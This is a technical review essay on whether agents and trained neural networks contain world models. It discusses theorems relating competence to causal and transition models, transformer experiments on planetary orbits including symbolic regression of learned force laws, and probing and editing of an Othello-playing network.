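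Few if any real systems cope with every intervention on every relevant variable. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with only some interventions to have a model of part of the causal network, but they haven't proved it.

Perhaps the theorem's most useful implication is that if the training data don't determine which way causation runs, no method of training on those data can guarantee low regret under all these interventions. A learner has this problem even with unlimited records of needles and storms. Unlabelled data from the changed conditions can help, because if a change to the storms also changes the needle readings, storms must influence the needles or share a cause with them.

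### Reaching many goals in one environment

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) keep the environment fixed and vary the goals. The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent always sees the current state and can eventually reach any state from any other. They define a world model as an approximation to the transition probabilities P, the chances that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

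A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, and its depth is the number of sub-goals in the sequence. Goals can also offer alternatives. A maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine, which takes several steps in order, or find an engineer and report the fault. The agent has a failure rate of δ if its chance of achieving each goal of depth up to n is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. An agent with δ = 0 may therefore still fail often, if the goals are hard. For any n above 1, the agent's choices determine every transition probability with an error of at most

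√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For example, a robot might have a button that opens a hatch with probability P. The experimenter gives it a goal that it can meet in two ways. It can turn left and then see the hatch open at most k times in 25 presses, or turn right and then see it open more than k times. The first turn commits the robot to one alternative, so an optimal robot picks the more likely one. When k is small, it usually turns right. As the experimenter raises k, the robot switches to turning left near the median number of openings, and dividing the value of k at the switch by 25 gives an estimate of P. The goal has depth 51, because the first turn counts as one sub-goal and each of the 25 presses counts as two (returning to the button and pressing it, then the outcome).

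With P = 0.5, n = 51 and δ = 0, the bound is √(0.5/50) = 0.1. The procedure's error is smaller here, since the switch comes at 12 or 13 openings and gives an estimate of 0.48 or 0.52.

For rare events, the bound can be larger than the probability being estimated. With P = 0.01, it is about 0.02. The hatch stays shut through all 25 presses with probability 0.99²⁵, or 0.78, so an optimal robot bets on no openings and the estimate is zero. It would bet the same way for any P up to about 0.027. A model that gives an opening zero probability could mislead badly, because even with P = 0.01 the hatch opens at least once in 100 presses with probability 0.63. Richens and colleagues accept that agents with limited goals need not learn rare transitions.

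Deeper goals tighten the bound, even for agents that do badly:

| True probability P | Goal depth n | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 51 | 0.9 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 501 | 0.9 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 51 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 5,001 | 0 | 0.002 |

An agent with δ = 0.9 can often pick the worse alternative, but not when that alternative's chance of success is less than a tenth of the other's. With hundreds of presses, nearly every value of k leaves one alternative with almost no chance of success, so even this agent's choices confine P to a narrow range.

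Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained the agents on records of random behaviour, and those trained on longer records could handle deeper goals. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so its worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem gave no guarantee. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and their error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. This suggests that good average performance may be enough to recover the probabilities accurately, at least in small environments.

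The result does not hold for an agent that only pursues goals it must achieve with its next action. Suppose turning left opens a door with probability 0.9 and turning right opens it with probability 0.8. The agent turns left, but it would do the same if the probabilities were 0.2 and 0.1. Richens and colleagues prove that we cannot infer useful bounds on any transition probability from the choices of an optimal agent of this kind, so such an agent need not have a world model.

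A system trained to predict one step ahead can still have a world model. If it gives a probability for every possible next state, its output already contains the transition probabilities, at least for the states and actions in its training data, so no theorem is needed to extract them. The theorems are about systems whose world model has to be inferred from their choices.

A correct table of transition probabilities can also lack causal information. If each state includes both the air pressure and the position of a barometer's needle, for example, the table may not show which one affects the other. Richens and colleagues conclude that handling new environments requires strictly more knowledge than handling new goals in the same environment.

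### Randomness, hidden states and memory

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem about goals to agents that choose at random. Their failure rate has to be below a half. An agent that settles every either-or goal by tossing a fair coin has at least half the best possible chance of success, and its choices reveal nothing. The new bound, for N attempts at a transition, is

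√(2P(1 − P)L/N) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N, where L = ln( 2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ) ).

For 25 attempts with P = 0.5 and δ = 0, this comes to 0.18 instead of 0.10.

Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for agents that don't choose at random. There are about 17 million different sequences of 25 presses in which the hatch opens at most 12 times, and the original goals list them all. One can instead ask the robot to choose between a run of openings and a run of failures. If an optimal robot prefers seven failures in a row to a single opening, but a single opening to eight failures in a row, P must lie between 0.188 and 0.203.

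The result for random agents still holds when the agent can't fully see what state it is in, and, surprisingly, even when every state looks the same. Cifuentes explains that this is because the goals refer to the true states and have no time limit. The agent only needs its knowledge to choose its first move. After that, it can do as well as possible by wandering at random until it has made enough attempts, and it may achieve a goal without being able to tell. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, an optimal agent might not need to know anything about the hidden states. Cifuentes adds that the result might also be false if the agent were penalised for slowness. The reliance on true states is a serious limitation when applying the theorem to systems trained on recorded data, because their training scores them on observations.

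In all these results the agent knows its goal, and in Richens and Everitt's it also knows which intervention has occurred. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that has to work out which of several environments it is in. Suppose that two environments require different actions in the same state, and that any good policy is likely to pass through that state. An agent with the same memory in both environments would act the same way in both, and so would do badly in at least one. Near-optimal performance in both therefore requires different memories. Yamin, Deka and colleagues also report that Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) extended the theorem about interventions to decisions that affect the environment.

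The test used a small maze where a corridor leads to a fork and the agent has to go up or down. In one version the controls work normally, and in the other "up" and "down" are swapped. A network without memory reached its goal in only 19 per cent of episodes. Simply picking a direction would have given 50 per cent, but the network often failed to commit to either arm. Networks with some form of memory succeeded in 75 to 88 per cent of episodes. When these networks first arrived at the fork, a probe of their internal activity could not identify which version they were in. After they had tried one arm and come back, the probe was right at least 97 per cent of the time.

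This shows that the networks remembered one useful fact about their environment, which is much less than a world model. Yamin and colleagues do prove that one can decode transition probabilities from memory, but their proof depends mostly on assuming that the memory is good enough to predict the value of extra goals designed to test those same probabilities.

### Regulators

Claims of this kind go back to cybernetics. In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a paper titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that keeps a system within desired limits, as a thermostat does. They proved something weaker than the title. According to Richens and colleagues, the proof shows that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its system as predictable as possible must respond to each state in a fixed way. Conant and Ashby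 counted that fixed response as a model, but a device that did the same thing in every state would also qualify.

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of the theorem that covers every good regulator, by changing what it means to have a model. Suppose there is a set R of acceptable pairs, each made up of a state of the regulator and a state of its environment, and that a system that starts in R never leaves it. For each state of the regulator, an observer can then say that the regulator "believes" the environment to be in one of the states that R pairs with it. For example, if a thermostat's heater is only ever on when the room is between 19 and 22 degrees, the observer can treat "on" as the belief that the temperature is in that range. Because the system stays in R, these beliefs change consistently as new readings arrive, and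 they are never false.

Virgo and colleagues point out that the model may be trivial. A doorstop holds a door open, so an observer can credit it with a belief about the door, but it has only one state and the belief never changes. The theorem covers the doorstop as well as a detective whose beliefs change with every clue, and Virgo and colleagues say that the model belongs to the observer as much as to the system. The theorem therefore can't settle whether a neural network has learned how its environment works. The theorem of Richens and colleagues is more demanding, since it can be used to recover the environment's actual probabilities from the agent's choices, and a doorstop would fail almost all of the goals they consider.

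Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, connects regulation with compression. Suppose that turning on a regulator shortens the shortest description of a world's output by Δ bits, and that knowing the regulator shortens the shortest description of the world itself by M bits. Ruffini assigns higher prior probability to shorter programs and shows that, given the output, the probability of any pair of world and regulator is at most a constant times 2^(M − Δ). With Δ = 30 and M = 10, this bound is about a millionth of the constant. Regulators that greatly simplify the output therefore probably share a lot of information with the world. But shared information needn't be enough to answer any question about an intervention, and no algorithm can compute the length of the shortest description in general.

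Ruffini also describes the internal model principle, an exact result from control engineering. In linear systems, a controller that completely cancels a class of disturbances, and keeps doing so when the system changes slightly, must contain a copy of the process that generates them. For example, to cancel a steady hum, it needs an internal oscillator at the same frequency. This is a model in a much stronger sense than the doorstop's, but the proof covers only linear systems, and extending it to other systems requires further assumptions.

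### From training to competence

An accurate table of transitions may still not provide the explanation one wants. Suppose a spacecraft could achieve any goal in a simplified solar system. We could work out from its choices what each engine burn does there but, as with Kepler's rule, we would learn nothing about what would happen if the star were heavier. The theorem about goals allows this gap, but the theorem about interventions would rule it out for an agent that coped with every change in the star's mass.

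The table also lists every transition separately, whereas Newton's law covers all of them with one formula. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 entries, and adding a single yes-or-no variable quadruples that number. The table still explains something by Woodward's standard, since it can be used to work out what would happen if the agent acted differently. The proof applies equally to an agent that has memorised the entries and one that calculates them from a law, though the two would probably behave very differently in a state they had never encountered. Richens and colleagues also say they have shown only that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

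A larger gap is that none of these theorems shows that training a system to predict will make it cope with many interventions or goals. Each assumes an agent that already copes with them and proves that such an agent has a model. Richens and Everitt say of their own result that agents trained across many environments have an incentive to learn a causal model, but can't learn one that their training data don't determine.

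The maze experiment also shows that a trained network can have the information it needs without having learned to use it reliably. Yamin and colleagues gave one network both a memory and a label stating which version of the maze it was in. A decoder could use that network's internal activity to predict the result of every move at the fork without error. Yet the network reached its goal in only 78 per cent of episodes, while a simpler network with the label but no memory always succeeded.

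The theorems are also hard to apply in practice. To show that a real system meets their assumptions, somebody would have to test it on the relevant interventions or goals, and would then already know how well it handles them. From the theorems, they would also learn that the system's choices contain enough information for other tasks in the same environment. Experiments would still be needed to find out whether the system itself could use that information, and whether training for prediction would produce a system that meets the assumptions.

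## Experiments with planetary orbits

Planetary orbits are a good test of whether training for prediction produces an explanatory model. Kepler's laws predict the orbits and Newton's law of gravity explains why Kepler's laws hold, so researchers can check which of the two a trained network resembles.

### A network trained on tracks

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on simulated solar systems. Each of the 10 million training sequences described a different system, with one star of 0.5 to 5 solar masses and up to ten planets, each with at most a thousandth of the Sun's mass. The simulator used Kepler's equation to calculate each planet's position on its ellipse over time, and ignored the planets' pull on one another.

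Each sequence listed the coordinates of every body, but not the masses, at regular intervals of a week in half the sequences and six months in the rest. Vafa and colleagues turned the coordinates into tokens by dividing the range from −50 to 50 astronomical units into 7,000 bins, each about 0.014 units wide. The network then learned to predict the next token, as a language model does.

The transformer predicted very well on solar systems it had not seen, with an R² above 0.9999. R² is the share of the variation in the outcomes that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always forecasting the average. A high R² is easier to reach here because planets move little between readings. Judging by the errors that Vafa and colleagues report, a forecast that the planet simply stays where it is would have an R² of about 0.998, measured against each orbit's average position.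 But the transformer's squared error was still about 6,000 times smaller than that forecast's one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller 100 steps ahead.

### The inductive bias probe

To test whether the network had learned Newtonian mechanics, Vafa and colleagues looked at how it learns a new task. One of the researchers explains in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* that a system would need a world model "to adapt to any possible task". In Newtonian mechanics, the future of a star and a planet depends only on their masses, relative position and relative velocity. In two dimensions, this state is six numbers. If a network represents the state, it should treat similar states alike after seeing a few examples of a new quantity that depends on them.

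The inductive bias probe turns this into a procedure:

1. Invent a quantity by taking a random weighted sum of the six numbers. Pick 100 sequences and one moment in each, and record the value of the quantity at those moments.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on these 100 examples. Fine-tuning means training a network further on a new task, starting from the parameters it already has.
3. Repeat this with new data until there are 100 fine-tuned copies, each for a different invented quantity.
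4. Give every copy the same new inputs. For many pairs of inputs, measure how far apart the predictions are, averaged over the copies.
5. Do the same with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the six numbers directly, and compare the two sets of distances.

Suppose two records end with planets of the same mass, at the same position and velocity, orbiting equally heavy stars, but one record has weekly readings and the other has readings every six months. The final states are identical, so the oracle gives both records the same value for any invented quantity. If the network's copies often give them different values, the network is extrapolating from something other than the state.

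The network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones. Vafa and colleagues found the same kinds of weaknesses when they applied the probe to the board game Othello and to movement along a short line of positions.

The inductive bias probe measures behaviour, whereas an ordinary probe can find information that the network never uses. But the inductive bias probe tests the network and the fine-tuning together, so a network could represent the state well and lose that representation when fine-tuning changes its parameters.

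### Five laws of gravity

Vafa and colleagues next tested the network on a real quantity, gravitational force. They fine-tuned it on the eight planets of our solar system, giving it the force vector at 1 per cent of the points. The predicted vectors should have pointed at the Sun and grown longer as a planet approached it, but many pointed elsewhere. An oracle that looked up the two most similar labelled states and averaged their forces did well on the same task.

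Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network to predict the size of the force in thousands of simulated systems, and used symbolic regression to find the law its predictions followed. Symbolic regression searches for the formula itself, as well as adjusting the numbers in it as ordinary regression does. PySR, the program they used, represents each formula as a tree, with variables and constants at the tips and operations such as addition where the branches join. It alters and recombines trees, adjusts their constants and keeps the ones that fit best.

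The search takes a lot of computation because ten symbols can form ten billion strings of length ten, although most of them make no sense as formulas. A longer formula can also nearly always fit slightly better, so PySR gives a high score to formulas that improve the fit a lot relative to the complexity they add, as Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues explain in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022).

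The right answer is that the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ is the planet's mass, m₂ the star's and r the distance. PySR found this law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples. From the transformer's predictions it found these:

| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
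| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample, which seems too strong. According to their appendix, the five "galaxies" are random draws of 1,000 points from the same test set, and a single fine-tuned network made all the predictions. All five samples therefore come from one function. If they produce unrelated formulas, the most likely reason is that no short formula describes that function, and the search returned whichever formula happened to fit each sample slightly better than the rest.

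The second formula supports this reading. Since m₁ is never more than 0.001, the formula gives about 0.54 for every planet, so the program in effect returned a constant. The table is good evidence that the predictions don't follow Newton's law, but weak evidence that they follow any other law.

### What a track reveals about mass

Asking for the force is also a problem, because the force on a planet depends on the planet's own mass, which has almost no effect on its orbit. A planet ten times heavier would follow practically the same path.

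The only other clue to a planet's mass is the wobble of its star. A planet of mass m₁ at distance a pulls its star around a circle of radius am₁/m₂. For masses and distances in the middle of the ranges that Vafa and colleagues used, this radius is less than a hundredth of the width of a bin, and they describe the star's movement as negligible in their appendix. So for most of the simulated planets, even someone who knew mechanics perfectly could not work out the mass from the track.

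Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by adding the force at two moments of each test orbit to the training data. The masses stay constant along an orbit, so anyone who knows the inverse-square law needs only one of these values to calculate the force elsewhere on that orbit. For example, if the force is 8 at a distance of 1 unit, it is 2 at a distance of 2 units.

The transformer did not receive the labels with the track when it made its predictions. It had to store them in its parameters during fine-tuning and then match the right ones to each of 1,000 orbits, whereas the oracle received both masses as inputs. The comparison therefore partly measures how well the network memorises labels, so failing it doesn't show that a network lacks the inverse-square law.

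This objection does not apply to two other results from Vafa and colleagues. In the solar-system test, they scaled the forces so that the largest on each orbit was 1, which removes the masses, and the network still got many directions wrong. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, between 0.0001 and 0.01 solar masses each. Both bodies in such a pair visibly move, and their distances from the common centre of mass give the ratio of the masses. The period and separation give the total mass, so a long enough track determines both masses.

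This network also did badly on the probe, and the formula derived from its force predictions was m₁/eʳ, which leaves out one mass and has the wrong dependence on distance. Even here, some of the masses would have been hard to infer, because two typical bodies 21 units apart would depart from straight-line motion by only about three bins over 500 weekly readings.

Vafa and colleagues also tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three language models from 2025. Each model received 450 positions of a planet relative to its star, with the size of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. The models were not told that the numbers were forces. They did not need to know the masses, because a single constant fits the whole orbit and can be worked out from the forces given. Most of the predictions were still poor. The test was small, with only five solar systems per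 model and no fine-tuning, and it is hard to say how much of the failure was due to not recognising that the numbers were forces.

### Coordinates, noise and memory

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argued that the network had failed because of how Vafa and colleagues set up the task. They first suspected the use of 7,000 bins. A transformer starts training with no information about how its tokens are related, so it initially treats neighbouring bins as no more related than bins at opposite ends of the solar system, and it has to learn their order from the data.

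Liu and colleagues examined the trained network that Vafa and colleagues released. They fitted a linear probe to its embeddings, the lists of 768 numbers that each represent one bin before the network processes them further. The probe recovered the bins' coordinates with an R² of about 0.86. When they used the recovered coordinates to draw a circular orbit, it appeared as four blurred clouds. They argue that a network without a proper map of space can't calculate distances reliably, let alone forces.

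In a simpler experiment with sine waves, they measured how the map depends on the number of bins V and the number of training tokens D. Over the range they tested, the shortfall was approximately

1 − R² = 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15.

Eight times as many bins therefore make the shortfall about 16 times larger, and making up for it takes about 11 times as much data.

I doubt the bins are the only cause. The network predicted positions extremely well, which suggests that its later layers recover much of the spatial order that a linear probe of the embeddings misses. Liu and colleagues accept that the map could exist in a nonlinear form.

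One way around the problem is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that it worked less well than bins. Liu and colleagues found that accumulating errors were a likely reason. When a network forecasts many steps, each forecast becomes an input for the next, and small errors build up until the predicted planet falls into the star or flies away. Bins limit this by restricting each forecast to a fixed set of values. Liu and colleagues instead added random noise to the past positions during training to teach the network to handle imperfect inputs. With the right amount of noise, the continuous version beat the version with bins at every amount of data they tried.

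Liu and colleagues then varied how many past positions the network could use. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.998, and the force less well, at about 0.9. With only two positions, the probes recovered the force at about 0.999 and the ellipse at about 0.9. The researchers call the first network Keplerian and the second Newtonian.

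The reason for the second result is visible in the equation of motion. For a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) = 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + Δt² × acceleration.

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line. Only the last term involves gravity, and it depends on the current position alone. A network given just two positions can predict accurately only if it computes the acceleration, which is the force per unit of the planet's mass. The experiment therefore shows that a transformer can learn this function when accurate prediction requires it, but given a longer record, the network went back to using the ellipse.

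The ellipse also gave better forecasts. Networks given longer records predicted many steps ahead with lower error, because fitting a curve to many points averages out the noise. Choosing between these networks by test score would therefore select the one with the less explanatory representation.

### Would the force model extrapolate further?

Liu and colleagues suggest that a network with a mechanism like Newton's would predict accurately in situations far outside its training data, where a curve-fitter would fail, but they present this as speculation and do not test it. Their set-up gives a reason to doubt it. The star had the same mass in every training orbit, so these orbits, like those in Kepler's data, contain no information about how the force depends on the star's mass.

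Suppose the two-position network has learned the acceleration perfectly, and someone gives it a planet on a circular orbit 1 unit from a star four times as heavy as the one in training. The planet moves twice as fast as it would on a circular orbit around the lighter star. At that distance, a planet escapes the lighter star if it moves at more than √2 (about 1.41) times the circular-orbit speed. The network would therefore forecast that the planet flies off into space, when it actually stays in orbit.

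Training on stars of different masses would not be enough to fix this. Two positions give the planet's location and velocity, but measuring how strongly the star bends the path takes a third. A network with a long record could in principle infer the star's mass from the motion. Unless it were given the mass, a network limited to two positions could not handle a change of star, which is the kind of change for which Newton's law is most useful, even though that limit is what made the network compute forces.

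### Reading the force without fine-tuning

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, raised a different objection to the original experiment. They thought the network had learned the physics and fine-tuning had destroyed that knowledge. They trained a transformer of the same size on orbits, froze its parameters and fitted a linear read-out of the force to the activity in one of its later layers. On 50 test sets with changed conditions, the read-out's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. After full fine-tuning, as in the original experiment, the correlation was 0.05. A linear read-out from the raw coordinates reached 0.45, so the network's processing had made the force easier to read out.

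Internò and colleagues also found that fine-tuning mostly altered the network's deeper layers, where the planet's speed and its distance from the star became harder to read. They attribute this to the fine-tuning data, in which every star had a mass of exactly 1, so the network could reduce its error without keeping its more general representation. This explanation fits the solar-system test, but it can't explain the failure to predict the size of the force, because Vafa and colleagues used stars of many masses in that test.

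The frozen network also had weaknesses. For Venus the correlation fell to about 0.4, and for Uranus the read-out followed the changes in the force but was wrong about its size by about 70 per cent. When Internò and colleagues applied symbolic regression to the read-out, the best formula was 0.1/r² plus a leftover term made of sines. The inverse-square term contains neither mass. In the simplest formula they list, 1/(1/r + 1.16), the force grows with distance.

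Being able to read the force from a network's internal state doesn't prove that the network has learned Newtonian mechanics. By Kepler's second law, a line from the star to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, so the planet's angular speed along a given orbit is proportional to 1/r², as is the force. If a planet moves from 2 units to 1 unit from its star, both become four times as large. A network that tracked angular speed to continue an ellipse would therefore contain a quantity proportional to the size of the force on that orbit. The direction of the force is the direction of the star. To distinguish such a network from one that has learned Newtonian mechanics, an experimenter has to compare orbits around stars of different masses and check that the read-out changes by the right factor.

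The two teams also measure different things. Vafa and colleagues test what they call a learning algorithm, a network together with a way of adapting it, because people use such networks by adapting them to new tasks. Internò and colleagues test what information the network holds before any adaptation. A network could hold most of the information it needs to work out a force and still extrapolate badly after ordinary fine-tuning.

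### Changed orbits and a heavier star

Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, came closer to testing extrapolation. They kept the bins and trained transformers of about the same size on 100,000 systems of two light bodies, comparing a plain version with versions that had some physics added. They then fine-tuned each network on the forces at 25 points of an orbit and tested it on other points and on changed orbits without further training.

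The score for force direction was the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true directions, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a right angle. The best version took positions relative to the star as inputs and was also trained to predict how its own internal activity would change as the body moved.

| Test | Plain network | Best version |
|---|---|---|
| Original orbits | 0.337 | 0.544 |
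| Orbits with eccentricity 0.45 | 0.308 | 0.508 |
| Star twice as heavy | 0.271 | 0.413 |

Added structure helped, and most of the advantage remained after the changes. But the scores are low. A cosine of 0.544 corresponds to an angle of 57 degrees, when the correct direction is always toward the star. These figures also come from a single training run of each network. The test with the heavier star is less demanding than it sounds, because the direction of the force doesn't depend on the star's mass. Christou and colleagues note that the real test is whether the size of the force scales correctly with the mass, which they leave for later work.

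Which version forecast positions most accurately depended on the test conditions. On ordinary test orbits, the version that calculated the bodies' relative positions and velocities was the most accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.063, compared with 0.140 for the version with the extra training task. On very elongated orbits and in forecasts over 400 steps, the version with the extra task was more accurate. Very elongated orbits were rare in the training data but not absent, so a change in how often familiar cases occur was enough to reverse the order.

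They also trained a plain network to output each body's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. This cut its average forecast error over five training runs from 0.86 to 0.14, although the forecasts never used the angular momentum output. Training it to output a similar quantity that isn't constant gave an average error of 2.0. This suggests that the choice of quantity matters, but the results varied a lot between runs, and angular momentum gave the lower error in only three of the five.

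Liu and colleagues' claim that the force-based network would extrapolate further remains untested, because none of these experiments compares how well their two networks predict orbits around a heavier star.

### Recovering the law from the solar system

Researchers had already recovered Newton's law from orbits by building more physics into the learner. Lemos and colleagues used NASA's records of the positions of 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) at half-hour intervals. They trained the learner on 30 years of data and kept another three years for testing.

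Lemos and colleagues trained a graph network, which represents each body as a point and each pair of bodies as a link. A neural network calculates a force for each of the 465 links from the separation of the two bodies and one adjustable number per body. The graph network adds up the forces on a body and divides the total by that body's number to get its acceleration. Training adjusts the neural network and the 31 numbers together until the accelerations match the records. The numbers then serve as masses. The researchers supplied only the Sun's mass, which they set to 1 to fix the scale.

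This design assumes a good deal of physics:

- Force equals mass times acceleration, which is Newton's second law.
- The two bodies in a pair pull on each other with equal and opposite forces, which is his third law.
- Only relative positions matter, so moving the whole solar system changes nothing.
- No direction in space is special. Lemos and colleagues encouraged the network to learn this by rotating the data at random during training.

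The researchers still had to find how the force depends on the masses and the distance. After training, they applied PySR to the neural network that calculates the forces. PySR tried more than 100 million formulas, and Newton's law of gravitation scored best. Long forecasts with this formula were more accurate than the network's, which began to drift after several months. The formula captured the regular part of what the network had learned, without many of its small errors.

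Lemos and colleagues then replaced the neural network with the formula and fitted the masses again, which reduced the average error in the masses from 9.1 per cent to 1.6 per cent. The largest errors were for bodies that hardly affect any others, such as Mercury and Venus, which have no moons, and a few very small moons. The learner cannot infer a body's mass from that body's own motion, so it has to use the motion of its neighbours. The force test of Vafa and colleagues has the same problem.

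The records include the moons of several planets, so the central mass varies, unlike in Kepler's data. Lemos and colleagues say their formula should therefore work at any scale, including that of galaxies, while their neural network is reliable only on inputs that resemble its training data. The formula contains the masses and the distance as variables, so anyone can apply it to a heavier star. But it will work there only if gravity is the same elsewhere, which no record of the solar system can establish.

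Other methods of symbolic regression build in different assumptions. *Celestial Machine Learning* (2023), which applies one of them to the orbit of Mars, describes three families. Some methods take a fixed list of possible terms and fit their coefficients, preferably setting most of them to zero. Others, including PySR, evolve whole formulas. Methods in the third family, such as AI Feynman, first train a neural network on the data, then use it to test whether the unknown formula has properties such as symmetry or can be split into parts. If the formula can be split, the program can search for each part separately.

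Each method finds a law only if the law is short when written in the terms the method uses. Lemos and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their terms with Newton's mechanics in mind. Scientists studying a system with unknown laws would have to guess which assumptions to make. They also could not check the resulting formula against a textbook, so they would have to test it by changing the conditions.

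## Experiments with board games, maps and arithmetic

In board games, street maps and arithmetic, the rules are exact, the input fully determines the state, and an experimenter can work out the right answer for every case. By contrast, it can be hard to say what a network trained on planetary orbits could have learned, because the planets' recorded positions may not be enough to determine their masses.

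### A network that plays Othello

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colours of the discs already on the board, which may have changed several times since they were placed.

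Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer to predict the next move in Othello from a list of the squares played so far. The training data didn't include the board or the rules. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 110,000 championship games. The top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time for the version trained on random games and 5.17 per cent for the version trained on championship games, compared with 93 per cent for an untrained network.

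To check for memorisation, Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and left every game that began with it out of the training data, which removed a quarter of all possible games. The network's error rate was still only 0.02 per cent. Different games can reach the same position, so some of the test positions may have appeared in training, but never through those sequences of moves.

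The researchers then tested whether they could read the state of the board from the network's activity. A linear probe, which can only take weighted sums, misclassified at least 20 per cent of squares. A nonlinear probe, itself a small neural network, misclassified 1.7 per cent. The same kind of probe misclassified about a quarter of squares when they applied it to an untrained network.

The linear probes did badly because they were trained to detect black and white discs. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network instead represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" classified up to 99.6 per cent of squares correctly. This representation suits the task because the rule for legal moves is the same for both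 players when stated in these terms. To recover the colours, a probe has to combine ownership with whose turn it is. A disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's, and a weighted sum of ownership and turn cannot separate those two cases from the two in which the disc is white.

Other researchers have found much the same. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe works even on a network with a single layer. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and concluded that all of them had learned the layout of the board.

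A probe can also score well even if the model doesn't track flips, because many discs keep the colour they had when placed. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore compares the Othello probes with predictions from summaries of the moves that ignore flipping. It concludes that the evidence for a world model is strongest for the "mine" and "yours" code.

### Reading activity and editing it

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give a simple example of a network that contains information it never uses. Suppose one part of the network's middle layer contains a model of the world, but the later layers take their input only from the other part. A probe would find the model, but erasing it would not change the network's output. They add that when a layer has many dimensions, some weighted sum of its activity may well match a simple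 fact about the world that the network never uses.

Researchers can test whether a network uses the information a probe finds in its activity by editing that activity. Li and colleagues stopped the Othello network partway through its computation and adjusted its activity until the probe's output changed for one square. They then let the network finish without changing the list of moves. If the network relies on its internal board, it should predict moves that are legal on the altered board.

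To score each edit, the researchers took as many of the network's top predictions as there were legal moves on the altered board, then counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves they missed. Over 1,000 positions, the edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. On 1,000 altered boards that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. No training game could have contained those boards, so the network extrapolated successfully, although each edit changed only one square.

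Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by adding a single vector to the activity at each layer, in the direction their linear probe had identified for "mine", "yours" or "empty". This left an average of 0.10 errors when they changed a disc's owner and 0.02 when they erased a disc, which is good evidence that the network itself uses the linear code.

The edits show that the network uses its board, but they don't rule out other methods. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the network often has the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where its board is complete. They suggest that a shortcut may be enough late in the game, when few squares are empty and each is more likely to be a legal move. Editing the board still worked in late positions, with 0.112 errors, so the network probably has more than one way of finding legal moves.

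### Learning something new about the board

A network could use an internal representation of the board to choose moves without using it to learn anything else. Vafa and colleagues tested this with their inductive bias probe, which fine-tunes copies of a network on invented quantities and compares how the copies extrapolate. For Othello, they randomly assigned each board position a value of 0 or 1. If a network extrapolates from the board, it should give the same value to any two lists of moves that lead to the same position.

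Learning to predict Othello moves gave the transformer no advantage in treating equal boards alike or in telling different boards apart. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, the trained transformer scored 0.703 for treating equal boards alike, and a transformer with no previous training on Othello scored 0.708. For telling different boards apart, the trained transformer scored 0.624 and the other scored 0.843.

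The first comparison looks worse than it is because the untrained transformer scored unusually high. In the other four network designs Vafa and colleagues tested, training on Othello raised the score for treating equal boards alike, in one case from 0.228 to 0.632. The trained transformer's 0.703 was the highest score among the five trained networks. The second comparison is stronger evidence of a problem, because training made all five designs worse at telling different boards apart.

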